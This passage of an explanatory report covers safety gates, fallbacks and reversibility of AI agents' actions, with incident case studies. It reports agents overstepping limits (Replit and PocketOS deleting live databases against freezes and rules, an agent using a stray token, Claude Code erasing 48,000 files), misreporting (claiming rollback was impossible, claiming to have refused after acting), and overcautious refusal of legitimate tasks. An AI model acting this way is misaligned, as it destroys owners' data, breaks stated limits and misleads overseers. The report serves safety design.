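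An agent's words are an unreliable guide to what it will do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, gave seven models a small set of tasks that included deleting a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent called the request unethical and illegal, but then repeatedly read the database and finally tried to run code that would delete the record. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, but the example shows why a gate should check the call rather than the text around it.

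Yu and colleagues think Simplex is hard to apply to agents because agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. That difference alone shouldn't be an obstacle, since the proofs for Simplex hold for any primary controller. Defining the recoverable set and predicting consequences are much harder problems.

AI actions also vary far more in size than a car's. Acceleration stays within a narrow physical range, but two calls to the same payment tool can transfer amounts that differ by a factor of a million. A gate that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish them. Baheri and Wei therefore let engineers treat calls to one tool as different actions if their arguments matter for safety, for example when one call deletes a file inside a protected directory and another deletes a file outside it.

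Other people and programs can respond to an agent's action at once. A reader may copy a page seconds after the agent publishes it, and an order it places may start a machine in a warehouse. Other drivers also react to a car, but their cars obey the same physical limits. Baheri and Wei assume that the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever controller chose it. This assumption is reasonable for a file system but not for a fraudster who has learned to recognize a particular agent.

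A vehicle's backup takes over and acts, by braking or climbing, for example. Most safeguards for agents only refuse the action, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Baheri and Wei's filter relies on the agent being able to stop acting safely, which it couldn't do while steering a car towards an obstacle.

### Irreversible steps in vehicles, margins in software

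Vehicles also do things that nobody can undo, so the difference in margins isn't simply one between physical and digital systems. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' models, a spacecraft's fuel can only decrease, because thrust in either direction uses it up. The spacecraft still has a margin because it can burn only so much at a time. If it burns at most one unit per second and needs 40 units to reach a safe orbit, a monitor with a total delay of two seconds can wait until 42 units are left.

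A pilot can't take back an unguided bomb after releasing it, even if the aircraft keeps flying safely. Monitoring only the flight path is of little use here, as is monitoring only the agent's state, and any check has to come before the release. Engineers already use such checks where a single command could be dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues call them interlocks and give the example of a mechanism that keeps a lift's doors shut while the lift is moving, when a command to open them would be dangerous, though the same command is harmless once the lift has stopped.

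Unlike sending an email, committing to a take-off leaves a way to recover. Above a certain speed, an airliner can no longer stop on the runway. The pilots calculate this speed beforehand, and the aircraft takes many seconds to reach it, so they have time to abandon the take-off if something goes wrong. If an engine fails above that speed, they can still continue the take-off and climb away.

Much digital work, on the other hand, has plenty of margin for recovery. An agent can rewrite a draft fifty times without affecting anyone. It can put the wrong items in a shopping cart and remove them before checkout.

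A slow loss of money also has a margin in the strict mathematical sense. Pandya and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living. Their safety function is the balance minus that cost, just as a car's might be its distance from a wall. If the user has $3,000 and needs $2,000, the function equals 1,000. Suppose the assistant then signs a contract to pay $1,500 next week. The balance is still above $2,000 today, but the user will end up $500 short unless more money arrives. Like the car two feet from the wall, the assistant is in a state that is allowed but no longer recoverable.

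One study used reinforcement learning to train guardrails on outcomes of this kind in simulated shopping and driving. These guardrails identified unsafe behaviour more accurately than ones trained on labelled text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. Because the guardrails are learned, they lack the kind of proof that a formula for braking distance allows.

The distinction therefore depends on how large the biggest single step is compared with the distance to the edge of the recoverable set. Burning fuel and buying groceries usually involve small steps, although neither is easy to reverse. Releasing a bomb or emailing a confidential file can cross the whole distance at once. Actions also differ in how far their effects can be reversed, and *Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions on this basis, but even a completely irreversible loss leaves time to react if it happens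 slowly.

### How limits restore a margin

Physics limits what a car can do in one step, but developers have to set those limits for an agent. Desai and colleagues make no assumptions about how the primary controller works, but they need to know every command it could issue. That list determines R(x), so a shorter list can make R(x) smaller. Bensalem and colleagues similarly propose changing which tools an agent may use, and how long it may run before a checkpoint, to suit its current situation.

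At the law firm, the agent needs two actions to leak a file it hasn't read yet. It has to read the file and then send it. If software removes the mail tool as soon as the agent opens the file, the agent can't send it. A monitor that checks only the state can enforce this, as long as it acts between the two actions.

If the agent needs to keep a tool, developers can limit how much the agent does with it. For example, the shopping assistant has $3,000 and must keep $2,000 of it. Without a limit, it can spend everything in one purchase, so R(x) contains an empty account and the condition fails.

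Now suppose the payment service rejects any purchase above $50 and requires at least ten minutes between purchases. A monitor reads the balance every 15 minutes and needs up to 10 minutes to block the card, so its total delay is 25 minutes. In that time the assistant can make at most three purchases, worth $150. It may therefore continue as long as the balance is at least $2,150. More generally, it may continue while

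balance − (purchases possible during the delay × cap) ≥ amount that must remain

Starting from $3,000, the assistant would now need 21 purchases to break the rule instead of one, and they would take at least 200 minutes.

The example needs both limits. With the cap alone, software might make all 21 purchases within seconds, before the monitor's next reading. With only the ten-minute interval, the first purchase could empty the account. The monitor also has to check the balance often enough for the limits to help. If somebody checked it only once a day, the assistant could spend the whole $3,000 in about ten hours.

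The limits have to be in the payment service or in other software that the assistant can't change. An instruction to spend no more than $50 may influence the assistant's behaviour, but it doesn't make R(x) smaller, because the assistant could still request a larger purchase.

Several agents can also use up a shared margin without any of them exceeding its own limit. If ten assistants shop from the same account under these rules, they can spend $1,500 during the monitor's delay. Mehmood and colleagues address a similar problem, in which two robots must not collide but can't coordinate their movements, by making each robot responsible for half of the safety requirement. The ten assistants could each have a $5 cap, though a shared limit on the account would waste less of the budget.

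Limits can block actions that a task needs. An assistant with a $50 cap, for example, can't book a $400 flight without help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Progent, which narrows an agent's permissions automatically but requires approval to widen them. This makes sense because a new permission might add a state to R(x), while removing an action never does. To avoid blocking too many needed actions, Baheri and Wei's software weighs how much forbidding an action would reduce risk against how often the task needs it.

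The shop from the first section could limit its mailing in the same way. If each request may contain at most 40 recipients and the software sends one request a minute, the full list of 4,000 customers takes 100 minutes. If an employee spots the wrong price and stops the mailing after five minutes, about 200 messages will have gone out. The shop can't recall those, but honouring the wrong price for 200 customers should cost far less than honouring it for 4,000.

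This works because the harm grows with the number of messages. But the confidential file may do harm if even one person receives it, and a slower mail tool would only delay the leak. The law firm can remove the tool or restrict it to internal addresses. If the agent has to write to outsiders, something must check each message before it is sent.

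## Is refusing to act a safe fallback?

When a gate blocks a tool call, the usual fallback is to do nothing. If the gate blocks the shop's mailing, no customer sees the wrong price. Engineers like this fallback because it needs no manoeuvre. An automatic brake has to work on wet roads and with worn tyres, whereas a gate that refuses only has to stop the call from running. Refusing also leaves everything the agent controls unchanged, so a state that was safe before the request is usually still safe afterwards.

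The gate stops only the agent, while customers and other software keep acting and deadlines keep approaching. If the backup can only refuse actions, the recoverable set shrinks to the allowed states in which the agent could stop permanently without anything going wrong afterwards. For example, an agent that has read a confidential file but sent nothing can safely stop there. A car rolling towards a wall would crash if its controller did nothing, even if its brakes could easily stop it.

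### When doing nothing causes harm

Refusal doesn't help a system that is already in trouble. *SiLR* tests this on a simulated power grid with overloaded lines that only a series of actions can relieve. A strict gate allowed an action only if it left no line overloaded, so it rejected every first step and the grid recovered in none of 21 runs. The grid recovered in all 21 when the gate instead allowed any action that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload noticeably worse.

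A simpler rule, which checked only the total overload, succeeded in at most 9 of the 21 runs. On a wider set of scenarios it succeeded in 96 of 120, while the line-by-line rule succeeded in all 120. The total can fall even when one line becomes dangerously overloaded. If the overloads on two lines go from 10 and 10 to 19 and 0.1, the total falls slightly, but the overload on the first line nearly doubles. The gate in this experiment could predict every result exactly because the grid was a simulation. Operators of a real grid would have to allow for prediction errors.

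Refusing to act can also cause a loss when there is a deadline. If a gate blocks the shop's tax return on the evening it is due and nobody reviews the block until morning, the return is late even if the block was justified.

When refusing to act causes trouble, it is often because a task is left half done. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes a request to cancel a flight and rebook, with contradictory instructions for the new booking. Seven of 17 models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. Refusing to rebook then leaves the traveller without a flight. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes an agent whose bookings for a trip each succeed but together exceed the €1,500 budget. The software cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller still has to pay for it.

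### Blocked halfway through a database move

Suppose the shop asks an agent to move its orders to a new database. The plan has four steps:

1. Copy the existing orders to the new database.
2. Switch the website, so that it saves new orders there.
3. Switch the warehouse software, so that it reads orders from there.
4. Delete the old database.

At six in the evening, the agent completes step 2 and requests step 3. The gate blocks it because changes to the warehouse software need approval from a manager who has gone home. The website is now saving orders in one database while the warehouse reads from the other. If 30 orders arrive every hour, the warehouse will have missed 450 paid orders by nine the next morning.

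Blocking step 2 would have been harmless. The website and the warehouse would both have kept using the old database, and the shop could have waited a week for approval. After step 2, even going back takes work, because somebody has to copy the new orders into the old database, and more arrive every hour.

A gate that can only refuse should therefore have blocked step 2 until step 3 was approved too. That would have prevented this failure, but the warehouse software might still crash during the switch, so the shop needs a fallback that also works from the halfway point.

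### What agents do after a refusal

The evidence so far is discouraging about whether an agent can find an acceptable alternative by itself after a refusal. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) put gates around two small language models doing simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. After nearly 85% of interventions, the agent repeated itself or stalled until it ran out of turns. However, the models completed only 21.3% of tasks even when nothing went wrong, compared with 18.7% when the gate had rejected something, so the refusals explain only a small part of the failures.

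Telling the agent why the gate refused helps a little. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint. Agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of blocked actions after the fuller refusal, compared with 5.5% after the bare one. Some blocked actions had no acceptable version, so the ideal figure is well below 100%.

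The researchers also used software to search for a small correction to a blocked call and prove that the rules allowed it. The software found one for 88 of 252 calls that the gate had blocked because of a wrong value, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the correction was to send a refund to the customer's original payment method. The search ran only on records of finished tasks, so it is unknown whether agents would have done better with the corrections.

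More capable models don't always look for the safe option either. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, on controlling a simulated robot arm in a laboratory and a kitchen. In one task, the user asks the robot to clear a knife off a board, and the robot can put it on an empty stretch of worktop or in a child's toy box. When a safe way to do the job existed, the models took it in 55% of single-answer episodes, but in only 29% of episodes in which they controlled the arm step by step. The two GPT models never acted unsafely in the step-by-step episodes, but they declined or asked a question in 84% of them. Declining is harmless when a knife is lying on a board, but it would be worse in the middle of the database move.

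### A guardrail that learns to recover

Pandya and colleagues built a guardrail called ReGuard that replaces a dangerous action instead of only refusing it. Like the Simplex architecture, it has a monitor and a backup, but it learns both from outcomes in a simulator.

The method starts from a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which becomes negative when the system breaks the rule. The safety value function gives the smallest margin the system will ever have from its current state x, provided it does everything possible to stay safe:

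V(x) = max over all ways of acting [ min over all future times (margin) ]

The car 60 metres from a wall needs 25 metres to stop, so V is 35. If the wall were 20 metres away, V would be −5. The states where V is zero or more form the largest possible recoverable set.

The monitor scores a proposed action a by supposing that the agent takes it and the backup then does its best:

Q(x, a) = min [ margin just after a, V(state after a) ]

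If the score is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise ReGuard's backup, the recovery policy, replaces it with the highest-scoring action.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for an agent whose only input is text, so ReGuard estimates them with a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B. During training, the model tries actions in a simulator, which returns the true margin after each step, and the training software uses that margin to correct the estimates. Training requires no human labels for safe and unsafe text. The driving version trained for 66 hours on one graphics card.

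The simulated car in the driving test has no brake. It moves at a constant 10 metres per second past two round obstacles, and every half second the model steers it left, right or straight on. With ReGuard steering throughout, the car reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and crashed or left the track in 18.8%. A version given the car's full state instead of text reached the goal in 85.2% and crashed or left the track in 13.2%. A similar model trained on another AI model's opinion of each action succeeded in only 44.4% of runs, so training on outcomes seems to matter a great deal.

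### Why the monitor has to look further ahead

The researchers also trained a monitor that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash. The car travels 5 metres between decisions and has a turning radius of 12 metres, so if it is heading straight for the edge of the track, it must start turning at least 12 metres away. The next-step monitor raises no alarm until the edge is within 5 metres, which is too late to turn away.

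A better backup couldn't make up for the late alarm. One recovery policy, which had learned from the fully informed version, reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered for the whole run. When it took over only after an alarm from the next-step monitor, the car did little better than with no guardrail.

The same monitor had the lowest failure rate of all when its only response was to stop, because stopping ended the simulation before the crash and the run didn't count as a failure. Anyone comparing guardrails by failure rate alone would have chosen this one, even though the car reached the goal no more often than an unguarded one. On a road, a car whose software stops giving commands at 10 metres per second keeps moving and still crashes.

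ReGuard had the highest success rate when it acted as a guardrail for other models, including ones larger than itself, and it didn't need retraining for each one.

### The shopping test and the limits of the method

In the shopping test, an agent can remove at most five items from a cart before checkout, and the total must end up below $50. If the cart starts above the budget, an agent that refuses to click will fail. There were only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them (87.5%), as did GPT-4o without special training, while the small model on which ReGuard is based succeeded with five (62.5%). The tie with GPT-4o suggests that a capable general model may not need a specially trained backup for a familiar task like this one.

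ReGuard's monitor overestimates how often its backup can recover. In the driving test, it caught only 56% of the actions from which the backup would fail to recover (a true-negative rate of 0.56) and let the other 44% go ahead. The method has no formal guarantee, and it needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which most office work lacks. The models were small, and a guardrail trained for one safety rule doesn't automatically handle another.

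Later work on robots and control systems addresses some of these limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets a learned controller continue only if a backup can, with high probability, return the system to a region already known to be safe. It proves a bound on the total risk by adding up the small risks allowed at each step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) develops robot safety filters that take their rule from a description in words, so one filter can serve several rules. Both methods still need a good model of what actions do.

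### Designing a fallback for a software agent

Developers can also design a fallback by hand. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives the example of an agent that manages a fleet of electric vehicles. If a battery is overheating, the agent can reduce the vehicle's power, which is easy to reverse. If a check fails, the software takes no action on the vehicle, explains why and alerts a person immediately. Reducing power is itself an action, so engineers have to verify that it is safe on a motorway as well as in a car park.

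Like the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex, the fallback must be ready before the agent takes a step that makes refusal unsafe. For the database move, the gate would allow step 2 only after the shop had tested a way to continue or go back from that point.

If the agent pauses after step 2, the shop would have to pause the website too, because new orders would make the two databases drift further apart. The shop would lose sales, so somebody has to check how long it can afford the pause. They also have to check whether any call is still running. A call may also have taken effect without the agent receiving confirmation, so *Work Agents* (2026) recommends that an agent inspect the actual effect before it retries or repairs anything. Sankar and colleagues' system doesn't automatically retry a call whose outcome is unknown.

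A pause also has to be visible. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, agents that should have declined a task silently left it undone in 17.8% of runs. In another 2.6%, they went ahead and then claimed to have refused. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering agents, counts a missing result as safe only if the record also shows that the agent never started the analysis and that it responded properly to the problem, for example by asking for missing information.

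Sometimes it is safer to finish part of the task. The agent could complete step 3 and leave the old database in place, so that the website and the warehouse agree again and nothing is lost. The manager would have to approve steps 2 and 3 together in advance. The shop would also need to check that the warehouse can read the new database, perhaps with a test order, and that nothing else depends on step 4.

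Handing over to a person works only if somebody can respond in time. If an engineer on call can finish the switch within 20 minutes, the warehouse misses about ten orders instead of 450. The engineer also needs to know which steps are complete and why the gate blocked the next one. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies the notes one agent leaves for another and checks whether they still forbid the blocked action until someone has resolved the problem. A note can mention the problem and still fail this test, for example by presenting it as a minor caveat, and a note to an engineer could fail in the same way.

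The person's answer needs checking too. When models controlling Alt's robot arm step by step declined a dangerous request, a simulated operator pushed back without adding any information about the hazard. The models then carried out the request in 22% of cases, usually after the first reassurance, although the two GPT models never complied. Alt suggests that an override should require the person to acknowledge the specific hazard. For the database, the engineer might have to confirm that the warehouse can see the latest order, since replying "go ahead" doesn't show that anyone has checked.

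The shop could also restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state. Restoring the six o'clock copy at nine the next morning would erase the 450 new orders unless somebody had saved them separately. The shop would have to check first that the copy is complete and that restoring it won't destroy later work. An agent that resumes from the copy may also repeat a step, such as charging a customer's card. *Guardrailed Meta-Agent Loops* (2026) found that its system recovered the correct result after every simulated crash but sometimes repeated a call to its planning software. It recommends that reports of a successful recovery list both what the system restored and which steps it repeated.

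## Which AI actions can be undone?

Before a pre-execution check allows an AI agent's action, it needs to estimate how far somebody could reverse it. A backup can restore a shop's lost orders, for example, but it can't recall a sent email. Treating every action as final would interrupt the agent each time it saved a draft, while relying on every undo button would allow some permanent losses. The name of an action is a poor guide to whether it can be undone, because that depends on what copies exist, who controls them and who has already seen the result.

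### Older answers from databases, planning and learning

Database engineers faced this problem decades before developers of AI agents did. Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) divides the steps of a database transaction into unprotected, protected and real actions. Nobody needs to undo an unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file. If a transaction fails, the database must use its log to undo protected actions, such as a change to an account balance. A real action, such as a cash machine paying out notes, can't be undone.

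An agent's scratch notes, its edits to an order and its emails to customers fit these categories fairly well. But Gray's protected actions happen inside a system that logs every change, while an agent's tool calls may reach a dozen systems, some of which keep no log or keep one the agent's owner can't use.

In automated planning, software searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Researchers in this field call an action reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state before it, according to the summary in *POLAR*. Later work examines whether the same sequence works from every starting state. If an agent hides a product on the shop's website, showing it again always reverses the change. If the agent lowers a price, reversing the change requires a record of the old price. Planning researchers also distinguish a guaranteed return to the earlier state from one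 that might succeed.

These definitions assume someone has described what each action does. Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, can estimate reversibility from experience. In *Leave No Trace* (2017), Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and a second to return to the starting state. As it learns to return, the second policy also learns to estimate how well it could do so after a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the system abandons the attempt and switches to the second policy while it can still return, much as a Simplex monitor hands control to the backup.

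Grinsztajn and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), trained a model to predict which of two moments from the same run came first. If a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, the order is obvious, which suggests that the change is irreversible. If a door is open in one and shut in the other, either could have come first. The method needs no human labels, but a reversible change can look irreversible if it usually happens in one order. In an office's records, for example, drafts nearly always come before final versions, although anyone could turn a final version back into a draft.

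### From an exact inverse to none

An agent's action may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only for a limited time, a compensation that leaves some loss, or no inverse. *Can You Undo It?* sets three conditions for an exact inverse: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its owner must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A bank's log of old balances, for example, meets the first condition, but a customer who sends money to the wrong account can't use the log to get it back.

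The table places some common actions on this scale.

| Action | Best available reversal | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a separate backup | Exact inverse | The backup is current, and the agent can't delete it too |
| Deleting data that the host keeps for 48 hours | Inverse within a time limit | Somebody notices in time |
| Deleting the only copy | None, though somebody may be able to rebuild it | The raw material survives |
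| Making a payment | Compensation, often with a loss | The recipient or the payment company cooperates |
| Sending an email | None, though a correction may help | How soon the reader sees the correction |
| Publishing a page | None for people who have read it | How many read or copy it before it comes down |
| Running code | Anything from an exact inverse to none | What the code does |
| Disclosing a secret | None | Whether the owner can make the secret useless |

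Code is the least predictable entry because a tool that runs it can do almost anything. Even a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally reads data, can call a function that changes it. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats any unrecognized call as irreversible, and lowers that rating only for specific forms of a call that somebody has described in advance.

Its researchers also tested whether familiar undo methods restore the earlier state. In one test, they closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. Chromium (Chrome's open-source base) and Firefox restored text in a plain box, but Safari did not. All three lost text in a box with formatting. The researchers ran the browsers in different ways, so the results don't prove that Safari itself caused the difference. Still, a gate whose only input is the agent's request to close a tab can't determine whether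 someone's draft will survive.

An agent's action is harder to undo when other people have since added their own work. When somebody else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole earlier file erased the later edits in all eight tests. Merging the two versions kept the later edits if they were in a different paragraph, and left the file for a person to sort out if both edits were on the same line. In a database test, the researchers had an agent's tool create a table, added a row on another user's behalf, and then deleted the table to undo the tool's change. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the other user's row.

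They found a similar trap in Git, software that records a project's history. A standard command removes the latest commit, or saved change, from that history. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's commit and leaves the agent's in place. Checking the latest commit first prevented this, but only by blocking the undo altogether.

The same project rated 536 tools on 20 servers that agents can connect to. It judged that 333 had no lasting effect. Of the other 203, it rated 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. These ratings are consistent with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, because agents call the harmless tools far more often.

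The ratings are drafts, and people can easily disagree about them. One of the researchers reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI model, and the reviewed ratings matched the drafts for only 75 of 148 tools. Most of the rest received a stricter rating, partly because the reviewer made different assumptions about whether outsiders might see the change. Suppliers' own labels don't resolve these disagreements either. For example, the Model Context Protocol's labels can't show that a refund would offset a charge.

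### Why disclosure is the hardest case

A copy can undo a deletion by restoring the lost information, but it doesn't help after a disclosure, when the problem is that a stranger has the information too. Deleting the original message achieves very little, because the owner would also have to find and erase every copy on other people's computers, and even then someone would still remember some of the information. *Can You Undo It?* therefore allows developers to lower an action's rating if they have arranged a reliable backup, unless the action is a disclosure.

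Some secrets lose their value, which limits the damage from a leak. If the shop's agent posts a password in a public forum, the shop can make it useless by changing it, though anything a thief did with it in the meantime may still need repair. A company's financial results are sensitive until the company publishes them. But no one can replace a patient's medical history or the facts in the law firm's confidential client file.

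Disclosure is also hard to detect. A deleted database soon causes errors, but leaking a file leaves the original unchanged, so a monitor that compares the firm's files before and after the action finds no difference. An agent can also disclose a secret by requesting a web page whose address contains it, and many gates would treat that request as harmless reading. *Can You Undo It?* examined 29 successful attacks in recorded test runs. In 11 of them, a rule that blocked only changes would have missed the harmful step because that step was a web request.

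For the same reason, a gate can't classify a call without knowing what the agent has already done. Requesting a web page is safe if the agent has read nothing private, but may be irreversible if it has, because the request could leak what it read. The project's software therefore treats any tool that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

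### How POLAR scores an action

*POLAR* (October 2026) tries to turn the scale into a calculation. Its designers write down, for every tool that changes something, how another tool could reverse the effect. Each entry belongs to one of five tiers and has a weight w, between 0 and 1, for how confident they are in it:

- T1, an exact inverse, scores w
- T2, an inverse that works under a stated condition, scores w if the condition holds now and 0 otherwise
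- T3, a compensation with a loss, scores w × (1 − loss)
- T4, an action that uses something up for good, scores 0
- T5, an effect outside the system, scores 0

For instance, a compensation that has a weight of 0.95 and loses a tenth of the value scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The designers set the losses beforehand as fixed numbers, for things like a cancellation fee.

When the agent proposes one or more tool calls, the software first reconstructs the current state from the database and the calls that have already run, ignoring the agent's own account of the state. It then works backwards from the last proposed call, looking for an entry that reverses each one. The search ends when it has found a complete inverse sequence or reaches a call with no acceptable inverse.

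A sequence gets the score of its least reversible step. If an agent wants to change a seat (1), book a hotel that charges a cancellation fee (0.81) and notify an outside company (0), the sequence scores 0. An average would hide the irreversible step, since nine perfectly reversible steps and one irreversible step would average 0.9. POLAR refuses any change that scores below 0.80, or for which it finds no complete inverse, and replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

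Because the score is a minimum, it doesn't add up small losses. Ten bookings with a 10% cancellation fee score the same as one, though cancelling all ten costs ten times as much. The score also leaves out how bad a mistake would be. The software never runs the inverse sequence or simulates the state after the action, so the plan it finds for undoing the action is only plausible.

The researchers tested POLAR in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. Six AI models each attempted 50 tasks three times in each domain, giving 150 runs per model per domain. They repeated the whole test without a gate and with two other safeguards.

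POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations compared with no gate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. The two stronger models scored lower with the gate on airline tasks and much lower in retail. Qwen3.5-27B, the best airline agent without a gate, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in retail. The gate often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they have effects outside the system, even though customers have good reasons to ask for them.

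A further experiment casts doubt on whether the search for an inverse produced the gains. The researchers removed every tier except exact inverses. Since the airline's tools had no exact inverses, this version refused nearly every change, yet it raised the reward of one small model by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of experiments. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the difference means little, but the search may have helped only by making the agent more reluctant to act. Perhaps many of the airline tasks go better when a weak agent changes less.

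Task reward measures whether the agent completed its task correctly. Nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless, so we can't tell from the experiment how much harm POLAR prevented. POLAR's list of ways to undo an action may still help a person who has to approve it, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Deletions at Replit and PocketOS

Judgments about what can be recovered are sometimes wrong. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but nothing in the software enforced it. The agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin learned of the deletion after it had finished. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and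 it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

Accounts of a similar deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, conflict in several places. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account, published the day after the deletion. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume, which held the live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

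The project's rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless a user asked for them, but the rules were text that the model could fail to follow. Railway's software checked the token and ran the deletion without requiring confirmation. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it also allowed deletions.

On Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. Crane wrote that the backups had been deleted along with the volume, that the most recent usable copy was three months old, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't tell PocketOS whether it could recover anything. PocketOS restored the old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

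Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the customer got all the data back. Railway keeps separate backups in another location in case a data centre fails, and these survived. The deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane confirmed the recovery and said on the Sunday that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes must have begun long after the deletion, because Crane had posted a public message to the chief executive within ten minutes of it.

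The two companies also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been requesting narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab listed narrower kinds that already existed, including tokens limited to one project, but admitted that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Even a token limited to one project might not have prevented a deletion inside that project.

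The later accounts are better evidence of whether the data was recovered, because Crane's first post came before the data was restored and both sides later agreed that it had been. Some summaries still reflect the earlier account. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the agent deleted all backups and caused significant data loss.

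Even recovering all the data didn't undo Saturday's disruption. The rental firms had already turned to emergency manual work, and any bookings they had since entered into the old copy would have had to be merged with the recovered ones.

At the time of the incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its web dashboard for 48 hours, but deletions through its programming interface took effect immediately. A week later, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the data would be kept for 48 hours in both cases. If an agent made the same request again, the owner would have two days to reverse it. That delay is a recovery margin, in the sense used for vehicles, provided that an agent with the same token can't cut it short.

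This makes it hard to rate an action in advance. *Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes a reversibility ratio for each task, which depends on the task's tools and is known before the agent starts. PocketOS couldn't have calculated this ratio correctly because it didn't know what its token allowed or that Railway held other backups. A gate at PocketOS would have had to treat the deletion as irreversible, and that would have been right even though the data turned out to be recoverable.

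### 48,000 files and a television series

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project. The developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock options and to work on copies, not the live files, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). Ten of the eleven repairs went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project.

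Antipov (2026) explains in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that the existing script couldn't update the old copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete it. The copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted everything it found there. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy and 48,218 to the live project.

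The script deleted about 540 files a second. Each deletion was a small loss, as with the shop's slow mailing, but someone who noticed after five seconds would already have lost some 2,700 files. The agent reported the mistake to the developer only after the script had finished. A gate would have received a single request to run a script whose stated purpose was to delete an old copy, and would have had to trace 614 links to detect the mistake.

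The script also damaged the project's Git history, which might otherwise have allowed a recovery. Git could still list thousands of file names, but their contents were gone. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The developer had no current copy on another machine. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files a command can touch, but on Windows it needs an additional Linux component to work.

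All of this comes from one person's account. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original post has disappeared from Reddit, and Antipov points out that nobody has independently confirmed the number of files. The technical explanation is plausible, since programs that delete folders have often mishandled links in the same way.

Another widely reported loss probably didn't involve an agent. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, weeks before its premiere. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim, which rested on unnamed sources who said the production company had given an agent access to its server. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that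 the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

Nobody has published what the person who deleted the edit was trying to do, how long the deletion took or whether the software showed a confirmation prompt. The raw footage survived, so the company is editing the series again for 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) puts the lost work at hundreds of days, citing *Aftonbladet*. On the scale above, this counts as losing an only copy that can be rebuilt with considerable work, and the rating would be the same whether a person or an agent had deleted it.

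### An agent that published an attack on a volunteer

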